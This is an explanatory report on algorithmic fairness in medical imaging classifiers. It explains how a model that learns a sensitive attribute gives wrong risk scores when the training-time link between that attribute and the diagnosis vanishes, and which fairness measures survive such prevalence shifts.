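# Fairness algorithms under distribution shift: when the link between a sensitive attribute and the label disappears after training

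## What a sensitive attribute can tell a diagnostic model

A diagnostic image classifier takes a medical image, such as a chest X-ray or a photograph of the retina, and returns a score for how likely the patient is to have a particular disease. Researchers in algorithmic fairness study whether these classifiers work equally well for groups of patients who differ in a sensitive attribute, a characteristic such as sex, age group or race. They have proposed dozens of fairness algorithms to narrow the gaps in performance between groups.

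Many of these algorithms respond to the fact that a disease is often more common in one group than in another. A model can learn this association and score patients partly by their group, which becomes a problem if the association does not hold where the model is used. A distribution shift is any difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on. This report calls the shift a vanishing link when the attribute and the diagnosis are associated in the training data but much less so, or not at all, in use. Such links have many causes, from biology to the way a hospital recruits its patients, and the right remedy depends on the cause.

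### How a network learns to score an image

*Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual design, a deep neural network in two parts. The backbone, a stack of layers, converts the pixels into a long list of numbers called the representation. A final prediction layer multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. The numbers are unlabelled, so nobody can look down the list and find the entry for an enlarged heart or for sex.

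To fit the weights, developers collect images with a label Y from the medical record, 1 for disease and 0 for none. They run a batch through the network, measure the error of the scores, shift every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it, and repeat. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, for example, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) started from a standard network whose weights were already fitted to everyday photographs. They trained it on 70% of MIMIC-CXR, a Boston collection of some 357,000 chest X-rays, used 15% for tuning and kept the remaining 15% for testing.

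Standard training minimises the average error and imposes no fairness constraint. Its technical name is empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. For a yes-or-no label the usual measure of error is the cross-entropy, which charges a score r the amount −log r if the patient is sick and −log(1 − r) if the patient is healthy. Suppose the network cannot tell a certain set of images apart, and a share q of them come from sick patients. Giving them all the score r then costs, on average,

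−q log r − (1 − q) log(1 − r)

and this cost is lowest at r = q. So a well-trained network ends up close to the frequency of disease among similar images in its training data. The procedure leaves open what "similar" means. A shadow on the lung counts if it predicts the label, and so does anything in the picture that gives away the patient's sex.

### What images give away

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, although radiologists have mostly assumed that nobody can see race on an X-ray. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a random member of a group scores above a random non-member, which is 0.5 by chance. The networks reached 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms.

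The team then tested the obvious explanations. Body-mass index alone gave 0.55, and diagnoses alone gave at most 0.61. Age, sex, diagnosis and body build together reached about 0.65. In most cases one ninth of the image did almost as well as the whole, so the signal is not confined to one area. The team never identified the feature responsible.

People are much worse than models at inferring demographics from chest X-rays. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, gave 480 chest X-rays to three radiologists, each with more than ten years' experience in chest imaging. They also fitted a simple classifier to the internal features of CheXzero, a model trained on X-rays without disease labels. The classifier scored 0.92 for sex, 0.94 for identifying patients aged 18 to 40 and 0.78 for identifying Black patients.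 The radiologists did fairly well on sex, much less well on age and barely better than guessing on race.

How much an image reveals about a patient's group depends on the kind of image and the sensitive attribute. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, call this subgroup separability, and they measured it by training classifiers to predict the group.

| Image | Attribute | AUROC for predicting the group |
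|---|---|---|
| Retinal photograph | Sex | 0.64 |
| Skin image | Sex | 0.72 |
| Skin image | Age (under 60 or not) | 0.80 |
| Retinal photograph | Age (under 60 or not) | 0.81 |
| Skin image | Skin type (lighter or darker) | 0.89 |
| Chest X-ray | Age (under 60 or not) | 0.92–0.93 |
| Chest X-ray | Race (White or not) | 0.94–0.95 |
| Chest X-ray | Sex | 0.98–0.99 |

The lowest figure, 0.64, may be due as much to the small size of its dataset as to what retinal photographs reveal about sex. It comes from PAPILA, which has only about 200 patients, and Glocker and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks predicted sex accurately from such photographs.

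Many developers now freeze a large pre-trained encoder and train only a small prediction layer on top. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, examined three such encoders on CheXpert, a Stanford collection of chest X-rays. A linear classifier on the frozen features scored 0.89 to 1.00 for sex, 0.78 to 0.90 for age and 0.68 to 0.78 for race. Even with features from DINOv2, an encoder trained on general images with no focus on medicine, the classifier scored 0.98 for sex. The race scores are well below those from Gichoya and colleagues. This is roughly what one would expect, since a linear classifier can use only a weighted sum of existing features, while Gichoya's networks adapted all their features to the task.

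Heart ultrasound is a partial exception. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022) trained models that could predict age and sex from ultrasound videos, including videos from another institution. Predictions of race were less accurate and did not generalize well. Their experiments suggest that the models were picking up other characteristics that differed between racial groups in the data.

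### Inferring an attribute and using it

To test whether a disease model has picked up a sensitive attribute, researchers often freeze its representation and train a new prediction layer on it to predict sex or race. If the new layer succeeds, the representation contains that information. Glocker and colleagues point out that this does not show that the original disease-prediction layer uses the information, because the new layer has its own weights.

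A representation that contains only signs of disease can also reveal group membership. In *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) make this point in general terms. For example, if two groups are the same size, and 40% of one and 10% of the other have the disease, then four out of five sick patients belong to the first group. Anyone who knows only the correct diagnosis can therefore guess the group better than chance.

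To measure how much a diagnostic model uses an attribute, researchers have to remove the attribute and see how the diagnosis changes. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, did this with 230,697 X-rays, six frozen encoders and ten findings. For each of 24 patient characteristics, they subtracted the part of the features that predicts it linearly, refitted the disease classifier and recorded the fall in AUROC. They could decode sex at 0.942, yet removing it lowered AUROC by less than 0.001. For race, the figures were 0.83 and 0.0015. Heart failure was harder to decode, at 0.774, but removing it lowered AUROC by 0.018, the largest fall for any characteristic.

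The strength of the association between attribute and finding in the data explained about half of the variation in the loss. How well the attribute could be decoded predicted the loss poorly. The method removes only linear traces of an attribute. After the subtraction, a small nonlinear network still recovered sex at 0.97 and race at 0.91, so a more flexible disease classifier could still use them.

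Sharma (2026) found an apparently opposite result in *Shortcut or Overlap?*. Removing age and sex together lowered accuracy in all twelve combinations of encoder and task, by up to 0.09 AUROC for glaucoma on PAPILA. One possible explanation is that the classifier treats old-looking eyes as diseased. Age would then be a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in training without being a sign of the disease. The other is that glaucoma and ageing may change the optic disc in similar ways, so removing information about age also removes some information about glaucoma.

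To distinguish a shortcut from a biological overlap, Sharma paired each sick patient with a healthy one of the same sex and nearly the same age. (PAPILA patients were matched on age alone because the dataset yielded only 79 pairs, too few to match on sex as well.) Age and sex no longer predict the diagnosis among matched patients, so a shortcut should stop helping, while a biological overlap should persist. The loss disappeared, to within the test's resolution of 0.005.

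The two studies are consistent with each other. A classifier seems to rely on an attribute about as much as the attribute predicts the label in its training data. PAPILA's healthy subjects are younger than its patients, so age is informative there. Age was also among the three most heavily used characteristics in the data of Kim and colleagues, while sex was nearly useless. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, train models that encode more or less of the attribute and check whether the fairness gap changes with the amount encoded.

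### Three definitions of fairness

Of the two groups above, the one with 40% prevalence has attribute A = 1 and the one with 10% has A = 0. The model's score is R, and its decision Ŷ is 1 when R reaches a chosen cut-off.

Demographic parity requires equal rates of positive predictions in both groups:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

If 40% of one group and 10% of the other are sick, a perfect classifier flags 40% of the first group and 10% of the second, so it fails a test that requires equal rates.

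Equalized odds compares patients with the same diagnosis. It requires equal true-positive rates (the share of sick patients whom the model flags) and equal false-positive rates (the share of healthy patients whom it flags):

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 1), for y = 0 and y = 1

The flawless classifier passes, with rates of 100% and 0% in both groups.

Calibration by group concerns the score itself. In each group, patients with a score of r should have the disease with frequency r:

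P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) = r, for every score r and both groups a

Kina and Petersen (2026) explain in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* that standard training tends to produce calibration within each group by default, whereas developers have to enforce equalized odds. They also restate the well-known result that, when prevalence differs between groups, a score calibrated in each group cannot also have equal averages across groups among the sick and among the healthy, except in degenerate cases.

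Developers can try to enforce one of these criteria at three stages, and *Addressing fairness issues in deep learning-based medical image analysis* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2024) sorts the literature by stage. Pre-processing changes the data, for example by resampling patients until the groups are balanced. In-processing changes the training, for example by adding a penalty for differences between groups. Post-processing adjusts the trained network's scores or cut-offs without changing the network. In-processing was the most common, accounting for 24 of the 43 mitigation efforts that Xu and colleagues counted.

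### The same evidence, two different scores

Now let the link vanish. In training, prevalence is 40% in group 1 and 10% in group 0. In use it is 25% in both. Overall prevalence is 25% throughout, so the only thing that changes is the association between A and Y. In training their correlation is

(0.20 − 0.50 × 0.25) / √(0.50 × 0.50 × 0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.35

where 0.20 is the share of all patients who are both sick and in group 1. In use the corresponding share is 0.125, the numerator is zero, and so is the correlation.

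For example, an image might show a pattern that appears in 30% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones, whatever their group. Seeing the pattern therefore triples the odds of disease. The counts below are for 1,000 patients in each group.

| | Sick | Healthy | Sick with the pattern | Healthy with the pattern | Share sick among those with the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, group 1 | 400 | 600 | 120 | 60 | 67% |
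| Training, group 0 | 100 | 900 | 30 | 90 | 25% |
| In use, either group | 250 | 750 | 75 | 75 | 50% |

Bayes' rule gives the same answers without the counting. It says that the odds of disease after seeing the image equal the odds before, multiplied by the strength of the evidence:

- Group 1 in training: (0.40 / 0.60) × 3 = 2, and odds of 2 to 1 are a probability of 67%.
- Group 0 in training: (0.10 / 0.90) × 3 = 1/3, a probability of 25%.
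- Either group in use: (0.25 / 0.75) × 3 = 1, a probability of 50%.

A network that can read the group from the image and has minimized its training error gives the first patient a score of 67% and the second 25%. It still gives these scores after the link disappears, when the correct score for both is 50%. With a cut-off at 50%, it flags the first patient but not the second. A patient in group 1 needs evidence of only 1.5 to 1 to be flagged, while a patient in group 0 needs 9 to 1, although the correct requirement is now 3 to 1 for everyone.

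The network's only error is in the starting odds, so replacing them corrects both scores. Kina and Petersen's formula for moving a score from one prevalence to another changes 67% and 25% to 50% each. They also show the same kind of error in a real classifier for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. In their training data, the disease was linked to chest drains, the tubes doctors insert to treat it. On a balanced test set, the classifier was overconfident for patients with a drain and underconfident for patients without one.

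The size of the error depends on how clearly the image reveals the group. Jones and Glocker write the model's score as a weighted average of the group-specific answers:

P(Y = 1 | x) = Σ P(Y = 1 | x, a) × P(a | x), summed over the groups a

Here x is the image, and P(a | x) is the probability of the group given the image. Suppose the image contains no sign of group apart from the disease pattern. In the training data, 180 of the 300 patients with that pattern belong to group 1, so the score is 0.6 × 67% + 0.4 × 25% = 50%. This happens to be correct in use because overall prevalence has stayed the same. If the image also contains cues that favour group 1 by four to one, the score rises to 61%, and with perfect cues it reaches 67%. By this arithmetic, a chest X-ray exposes a model to nearly the full error, because it reveals sex almost perfectly.

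### Why a random test set does not reveal the error

Developers usually test a model on images set aside at random from the same collection. A random split preserves the link, so prevalence in the test set is still 40% in group 1 and 10% in group 0. Among test patients with the pattern, 67% of those in group 1 and 25% of those in group 0 are sick, as the model predicted, so the model passes the check for calibration by group. A model that predicted 50% for patients with the pattern in both groups would be right in use, but on this test set it looks badly calibrated in both groups and has the larger average error.

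Jones and Glocker point out that even a model that makes no errors on validation data with the same distribution as its training data still reproduces the bias in that data. A larger test set doesn't help, because it only gives a more precise estimate of performance on data with the same bias. Kim and colleagues, like most careful teams, keep all images of a patient on the same side of the split, but this prevents a different problem, in which the network recognises individual patients.

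In one of Sharma's experiments, fine-tuning a retinal encoder on PAPILA nearly doubled the association between its glaucoma score and age in healthy eyes, but the usual accuracy measure, AUROC, did not change.

Checking AUROC separately in each group does not help either, even with data from the new clinic in the running example. Information about the group raises or lowers all of that group's scores together without changing their order, so the model ranks patients within the group as well as before. The damage appears in error rates at a shared cut-off. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) also found differences in these error rates between race groups within hospitals.

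A tester can expose the error only with data that lacks the link. Glocker and colleagues approximate such data by resampling test patients with replacement so that the groups match in disease rates and age. In the running example, a tester would draw 250 sick and 750 healthy patients from each group, using each sick patient in group 0 two and a half times on average. Where the model predicts 67% and 25%, the observed frequency would then be about 50% in both groups. The procedure requires the attribute to be recorded for every test patient, and it assumes that sick and healthy patients look the same in the new clinic as in the old one.

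## Where the link comes from and what it means for it to disappear

Resampling a test set imitates a clinic without the link only if sick patients look the same in both places, and healthy patients do too. Whether this holds depends on why the attribute and the diagnosis are associated. Diagnosis rates of 40% in one group and 10% in the other could come from biology, differences in who gets to see a doctor, or how a hospital records diagnoses. Researchers use causal diagrams to distinguish these explanations.

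### Reading a causal diagram

A causal diagram has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023), in *No Fair Lunch*, explain the idea with smoking, bladder cancer, age and deafness. Smoking causes bladder cancer, because changing how much people smoke would change how many of them get the disease. The reverse is false, since people who develop cancer do not become smokers as a result. Age raises the risk of both bladder cancer and deafness. The diagram is therefore

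smoking → bladder cancer ← age → deafness

A missing arrow is also an assumption. This diagram assumes that age has no effect on smoking.

Two variables in a causal graph can be associated only if an open path connects them, whichever way its arrows point. For example, deafness and bladder cancer are associated because age causes both. Holding a common cause fixed closes the path through it, so the association disappears among people of the same age.

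A common effect, which statisticians call a collider, can link its otherwise unrelated causes when a study selects people by that effect. Age and smoking both affect the risk of bladder cancer but are unrelated in the population as a whole. Among bladder cancer patients, though, the young are more likely to be smokers than the old, since age does less to explain their cancer. Medical datasets are prone to this problem because they contain only people who reached a hospital, and both illness and social circumstances affect who does.

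### Disease features and attribute features

Besides the attribute A and the label Y, Jones and colleagues include Z, the disease a patient really has. Nobody observes Z directly, so developers train on Y. The image X consists of X_Z, the features that the disease causes, and X_A, the features that the attribute causes. In a photograph of a skin lesion, X_Z might be the lesion and X_A the colour of the skin around it. X_A can also include scanner artefacts, if the attribute is where patients live and each hospital has its own scanner.

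In the simplest unbiased dataset, the diagram falls into two unconnected pieces:

A → X_A  and  X_Z ← Z → Y

Jones and colleagues call a dataset unbiased if the attribute features add nothing about the label once the disease features are known:

P(Y | X_Z, X_A) = P(Y | X_Z)

In the running example, X_Z is the pattern on the image and X_A is whatever reveals the patient's group. The training data are biased because the same pattern indicates a higher risk in group 1 than in group 0. The new clinic's data are unbiased because the pattern indicates the same risk in both groups. This definition applies only to the data. A badly trained network can still perform worse for one group on unbiased data, which Jones and colleagues call algorithmic bias.

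The clean split is an idealisation. In *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction*, Makar and D'Amour (2022) rely on a similar idealisation for pneumonia and sex, which they think is plausible because pneumonia looks much the same on men's and women's X-rays. They do not extend it to electrocardiograms, where heart conditions look very different in children and adults.

### Three ways for a dataset to be biased

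Any open path from A to Z, X_Z or Y violates the definition. Jones and colleagues call the resulting biases prevalence, presentation and annotation disparities, respectively. For each, they give one medical example where the path seems unfair and one where it seems legitimate.

A prevalence disparity means that the disease is more common in one group:

P(Z | A = 0) ≠ P(Z | A = 1)

The running example is of this kind. In the legitimate case, a model predicts patient outcomes from brain scans, and age is a real risk factor for Alzheimer's disease. The link is unfair when a model predicts biopsy results from skin images and patients of different races have unequal access to a dermatologist. Such selection can by itself create a large difference in the recorded rates of disease. Suppose 25% of each group is sick. If sick people are twice as likely as healthy people to reach the clinic in group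 1, but only a third as likely in group 0, the clinic will record rates of 40% for group 1 and 10% for group 0.

Here the link disappears when the disease rates become equal across groups while sick and healthy patients look as they did before. Only the model's starting odds are then wrong. The clearer the disease features are, the less this error matters. If every sick patient and no healthy patient had these features, they would be enough to make the diagnosis, and unequal rates in the training data would do no harm.

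With a presentation disparity, the same disease looks different in different groups:

P(X_Z | Z, A = 0) ≠ P(X_Z | Z, A = 1)

Breast cancer looks different in men and women because of a biological difference in breast tissue density. An example of an unfair link comes from ultrasound, where referral policies differ between places, so patients in one place are scanned at a later stage of the disease.

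Suppose that 25% of each group is sick and that 10% of healthy people have the pattern. The pattern appears in 30% of sick patients in group 0 but in 60% in group 1, where doctors refer patients later. A patient with the pattern then has a 50% chance of disease in group 0 and a 67% chance in group 1, although A and Y are uncorrelated. Comparing disease rates between the groups would not reveal this difference. If the new clinic refers everyone early, the correct figure is 50% for both groups, and the model overestimates the risk for group 1 patients with the pattern. Adjusting the model's starting odds of disease will not help, because they were already right. The shift removes the link between the attribute and how strongly the pattern indicates disease. This is a broader sense of a disappearing link than the loss of the link between A and Y.

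An annotation disparity arises when patients with the same condition get different labels:

P(Y | Z, A = 0) ≠ P(Y | Z, A = 1)

Many large datasets use software to extract labels from radiology reports. If the software is more accurate on English reports than on Spanish ones, hospitals that write in Spanish get worse labels. A classifier can learn to recognise those hospitals by their scanners and reproduce the errors. The link can also be legitimate. In osteoporosis, for example, doctors may properly give two patients with similar scans different diagnoses because of their ages.

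An annotation disparity can disappear without any change in the patients, because only the labels have to change. The model would therefore look accurate on a random test set from the original hospital, and also on data from a new hospital with the same labelling errors. Jones and colleagues suggest relabelling the data under one consistent policy.

Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, turned the three definitions into experiments. They took five public imaging datasets and altered the data for sick patients in one group. In one version they removed half of these patients, in another they blurred half of their images, and in a third they relabelled half of them as healthy. They trained models on the altered data and tested them on unaltered data, so only the added bias disappeared at test time. The design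 treats the original datasets as unbiased, which is unlikely to be strictly true.

### Adding the hospital to the diagram

To describe a move from one hospital to another, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, add a variable S to the diagram. It is 0 for the training data and 1 for the data in use. These can come from two hospitals, and the same notation works for two periods at one hospital. In their diagram for skin disease, demographics affect both the condition and the image, and the condition affects the image. The joint distribution at each site is then a product of three factors:

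P(A, Y, X | S) = P(A | S) × P(Y | A, S) × P(X | A, Y, S)

An arrow from S to a variable means that variable's factor may differ between sites, and a missing arrow means the factor stays the same.

- S → A is a change in patient mix, such as an older population.
- S → X is a change in how images look for patients with the same attribute and diagnosis, for instance because of a different camera.
- S → Y is a change in the labels within each group, because of either different disease rates or different labelling.

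The running example has only the arrow from S to Y, since nothing changes except the disease rate within each group.

Moving a model to a new setting rarely changes only one thing. A new imaging device, for example, may produce different pictures and also reach different patients, who may be healthier or sicker than the old ones. Schrouff and colleagues call this a compound shift. They found all three arrows when they compared skin images from a US teledermatology service with images from Colombia. If a model becomes less fair after such a move, the vanishing link is only one of several possible causes. The pattern of missing arrows also determines which fairness measures carry over to the new site.

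Makar and D'Amour isolate the link more cleanly. They assume that neither sex nor pneumonia causes the other and that the association comes from the environment where the data were collected, so they draw a two-headed arrow between the two. They then hold the overall disease rate and the appearance of each kind of patient fixed, and vary only P(A | Y), the share of each group among the sick and among the healthy. In the running example, group 1 makes up 80% of the sick and 40% of the healthy in training, and 50% of each once the model is in use.

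The experiment used chest X-rays from CheXpert, sampled so that 30% of patients in every dataset had pneumonia. In the training data, women were 90% of the pneumonia patients and 10% of the healthy ones, so about 79% of the women and about 5% of the men had pneumonia. In the test sets, women's share of pneumonia patients ranged from 10% to 95%, and men's share of healthy patients was set to the same value. At 50%, there is no link between sex and pneumonia. These associations are much stronger than one would expect in an ordinary hospital, so the experiment is better evidence about the mechanism than about the size of the effect in practice.

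A hospital that monitors only the overall disease rate will not notice the change, because that rate stays the same. Statistical tests for shifts can also miss it. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) sorts shifts into changes in prevalence, changes in the images and mixtures of the two. A link that disappears while total prevalence stays at 25% does not fit neatly into any of these categories.

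### Predicting a cause or predicting an effect

So far the disease has caused the image, and the model has predicted the cause from its effect. Researchers call this anticausal prediction. In causal prediction, the model predicts an effect from its cause. In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) distinguish the two by asking whether editing the image beforehand would have changed the label. Editing a skin image would not have changed a biopsy result, so predicting that result from the image is anticausal. It might well have changed a dermatologist's verdict of "suspicious" after looking at the image, so predicting that verdict is causal.

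The causal direction affects which part of what the model learned remains valid. In the anticausal case, disease rates can change while sick and healthy patients each look the same as before. The correct score for a given image then changes too, as it did in the running example.

Makar and D'Amour's contrasting case is predicting cardiovascular disease from environmental risk factors. In a simplified version, one group has more heart disease only because more of its members smoke. If smoking rates become equal, the link between group and disease disappears, but a model that correctly predicts risk from smoking remains correct, because the change affects how common smoking is and not how much it raises risk.

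*Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) uses "covariate shift" in its standard sense, where P(X) changes while P(Y | X) stays the same. Schrouff and colleagues use the term more loosely for any arrow from S to X, so it may refer to different problems in different papers.

Castro and colleagues sort shifts by causal direction and by which part of the data-generating process changes. They treat a medical image as an imperfect measurement of the patient's anatomy, which lets them separate changes in patients from changes in scanners.

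| Shift | Direction | What changes | Possible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Causal | The patients' anatomy, through age, sex, diet or genetics | Often none, if the training data cover the new patients |
| Annotation | Causal | The label for a given image | Recalibrate the labels or relabel some of the data |
| Prevalence | Anticausal | The overall disease rate | Reweight patients using the new rate |
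| Manifestation | Anticausal | The effect of the disease on anatomy | None without strong assumptions |
| Acquisition | Either | The image of a given anatomy, through scanner or protocol | Standardise the images |

The table has no row for a change in the association between A and Y because the attribute is not a separate variable in this scheme. Within each group, though, a vanishing link like the one in the running example is an ordinary prevalence shift, with the rate falling in group 1 and rising in group 0. A prevalence correction can therefore work if it uses a separate rate for each group, but one based on the overall rate would do nothing.

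Chest X-rays are harder than biopsies to classify as causal or anticausal. If a label from a radiologist's report depends on the image, the task would be causal, but Castro and colleagues point out that the radiologist may also have seen blood tests or other results, which may have mattered more than the image. CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR both take their labels from reports. Treating them as anticausal, as Makar and D'Amour do with CheXpert, is a reasonable approximation if the reports mostly get the disease right.

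### Fairness as performance on a hypothetical dataset

Jones and colleagues use the diagrams to propose a general definition of a fair model. A developer draws the diagram for a dataset and decides, with expert help, which paths from the attribute are unfair. A fair model is one that would perform well on the same data with those paths removed, even though such a dataset may not exist. Under this definition, every fairness problem is a distribution shift problem. It follows, as Jones and colleagues later proved, that removing the attribute from a model's internal features cannot improve its performance unless the data it is used on differ from the training data.

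The 2023 paper requires perfect classification on the hypothetical data, while Jones and Glocker's 2025 primer requires only the best possible performance. The later wording is better because sick and healthy patients can look alike even in unbiased data, which makes a perfect classifier impossible.

The proposal allows for links that are biological and will persist when the model is in use, since a developer can classify the path as fair and keep it. If the rates of 40% and 10% persist in the new clinic, a model that ignores the group underestimates the risk in group 1 and overestimates it in group 0. For Alzheimer's disease, Jones and colleagues would let the model use age, and would supply it as an extra input if the scan did not show it clearly enough.

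Deciding which paths are fair is harder. Jones and colleagues suggest imagining an unbiased setting and asking whether the path would still be present there, which they call a "simplistic guide". This is close to circular, because describing an unbiased setting requires knowing which paths are unfair. It also confuses predicting whether a path will persist with judging whether it is fair. Unequal access to dermatologists is unfair by most standards, but it may well persist. A model designed for equal access would then give patients wrong risk estimates. A legitimate link, such as the one between age and Alzheimer's disease, can also disappear, for example if a memory clinic admits only people with clear symptoms and finds similar rates of the disease in its younger and older patients.

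Their practical checklist does separate these questions, with items on whether a disparity is likely to persist, whether it has a known biological mechanism, and whether a medical ethicist would accept the use of sensitive information. The answers can conflict, and the checklist has no rule for weighing them. For a model that only estimates a patient's present risk, the question of whether the disparity will persist seems to deserve priority, since an inaccurate score doesn't help the patient. The moral question matters more when a hospital uses the scores to allocate scarce care, or when labels reflect past neglect.

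Suppose a hospital has records for 1,000 patients in group 0. The records list 100 patients as sick, 30 of whom have the pattern, and 900 as healthy, 120 of whom have the pattern. Two very different explanations fit these numbers exactly, and more data of the same kind will not show which is right.

| Explanation | Really sick | Sick with the pattern | Healthy with the pattern | True risk for a patient with the pattern |
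|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital missed 150 cases | 250 | 75 | 75 | 50% |
| The labels are right, and a harmless version of the pattern is fairly common in this group | 100 | 30 | 120 | 20% |

Standard training produces a score near 20% in either case, which is a serious underestimate if the hospital missed the 150 cases. Choosing between the explanations requires finding out how the hospital made its diagnoses or re-examining some patients with a better test. Jones and colleagues call this general problem "no fair lunch". Any training dataset has rival causal explanations that fit it equally well but call for different models. They conclude that every method for reducing bias, and every measure of it, depends on causal and ethical assumptions, whether or not its users state them.

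The same dataset may contain both fair and unfair paths. Suppose the difference between 40% and 10% is partly biological, and the rates would be 30% and 20% if everyone had equal access to care. The right scores for patients with the pattern would be about 56% and 43%. Keeping the whole link gives 67% and 25%, and removing all of it gives 50% for both. In 2023 Jones and colleagues knew of no image-analysis method that could handle both kinds of path at once.

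These algorithms are also hard to test. A proper test needs biased data for training and unbiased data for evaluation, but researchers rarely know all the biases in a real dataset. Jones and colleagues note in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning* that anyone who had an unbiased dataset could simply train on it. Much of the experimental evidence therefore comes from datasets to which researchers have added the bias themselves.

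## Which fairness measures change when disease rates change

Suppose a hospital uses a trained model without changing its weights or cut-offs. The hospital's patients resemble those in the training data, except that the disease has become rarer in one group and more common in the other. Some fairness measures then keep exactly the values they had on the training data, while others almost always change. Simple algebra is enough to identify which ones change.

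Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, assume that for each diagnosis y and each group a,

P(X | Y = y, A = a) is the same in training and in use

So within each group, the sick patients have the same mix of images in both places, and so do the healthy patients. The prevalence within each group and the sizes of the groups can change freely. The running example, in which prevalence goes from 40% and 10% to 25% in both groups, is a shift of this kind. Biswas and Mukherjee (2020) had already studied such shifts in *Ensuring Fairness under Prior Probability Shifts*, but they proposed a new fairness criterion, while Asiaee and Aryan ask what happens to the standard ones.

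### Error rates do not depend on prevalence

A fixed classifier flags a fixed set of images in each group. Call the set for group a F_a. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the probability that a sick patient's image falls in this set:

TPR_a = P(X ∈ F_a | Y = 1, A = a)

The right-hand side depends only on the distribution of images from sick patients in group a, which by assumption is the same in both places. The number of such patients does not affect it. The same argument with Y = 0 covers the false-positive rate (FPR). Each group therefore keeps both of its rates, so if equalized odds held before the shift, meaning both rates were equal across groups, it still holds afterward. The argument works for every cut-off, so the AUROC within each group stays the same too.

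The proof applies only if the classifier stays the same. If a clinic moves a cut-off or recalibrates the scores, it is using a different classifier, with different error rates.

Measures that combine the two error rates with prevalence are less stable. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023), which covers 30 medical image classification tasks, illustrates this with a classifier that detects 80% of sick patients and clears 90% of healthy ones at any prevalence. Its Matthews correlation, which measures how well decisions match diagnoses, falls from 0.70 to 0.56. These values correspond to a drop in prevalence from 50% to 10%.

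### Positive rates and predictive values drift

Demographic parity compares positive rates, the share of each group that the model flags. Flagged patients are either sick or healthy, so with π for the prevalence in a group,

positive rate = π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR

With TPR and FPR held constant, the share of people the classifier flags as sick is FPR + π × (TPR − FPR), where π is the disease rate. This share changes linearly with π, and the slope is TPR − FPR. The slope is steeper when the classifier is better at separating sick from healthy people, so parity in the share flagged is more sensitive to changes in disease rates in more useful models.

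The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who are really sick:

PPV = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

By Bayes' rule, the odds that a flagged patient is sick are the prevalence odds, π / (1 − π), multiplied by TPR / FPR. If prevalence in a group changes, so does its PPV, unless the classifier makes no false alarms. Calibration by group fails for the same reason, which is why the scores in the running example went wrong.

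### Parity in training becomes a gap in use

If two groups have the same TPR and the same FPR, their positive rates differ by

(π₁ − π₀) × (TPR − FPR)

This is zero only if the groups have equal prevalence or the classifier is no better than chance. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) reaches the same conclusion and illustrates it with a hypothetical bank. A third of the bank's older mortgage applicants and a tenth of its younger ones would repay on time. The paper's example of a classifier that satisfies both statistical parity and equalized odds selects 30% of the applicants who would repay and 30% of those who would not, so it is no better than chance.

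A developer who wants parity while 40% of one group and 10% of the other are sick must therefore accept unequal error rates. One way to get parity is to lower the cut-off for group 0, so that the model flags more of its sick patients and also more of its healthy ones. Suppose this leads to the following rates:

| | Prevalence | TPR | FPR | Positive rate | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, group 1 | 40% | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 82% |
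| Training, group 0 | 10% | 0.88 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 26% |
| In use, group 1 | 25% | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 70% |
| In use, group 0 | 25% | 0.88 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 51% |

The model flags both groups at the same rate in training, but the rates differ by 0.18 in use. The developer lowered the cut-off for group 0 to make up for its lower disease rate. At the new clinic the disease rates are equal, but the lower cut-off remains. Among 750 healthy patients in each group, the model now raises 210 false alarms in group 0 and 75 in group 1. Among 250 sick patients in each group, it misses 30 in group 0 and 75 in group 1. The overall share of flagged patients is still 34%, so a hospital that tracks only this number will not notice the change.

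A model with equal error rates across groups can still flag them at different rates if their disease rates differ. With a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.20 in both groups, it flags 44% of group 1 and 26% of group 0 in training, a gap of 0.18. When the link between group and disease disappears completely, equalized odds implies demographic parity, so the model flags 35% of each group in use.

Asiaee and Aryan prove that the failure of parity is almost unavoidable. Suppose a classifier has parity at prevalences π₀ and π₁, and again at new prevalences π₀′ and π₁′. Writing out the two equations and subtracting one from the other gives

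(π₀′ − π₀) × (TPR₀ − FPR₀) = (π₁′ − π₁) × (TPR₁ − FPR₁)

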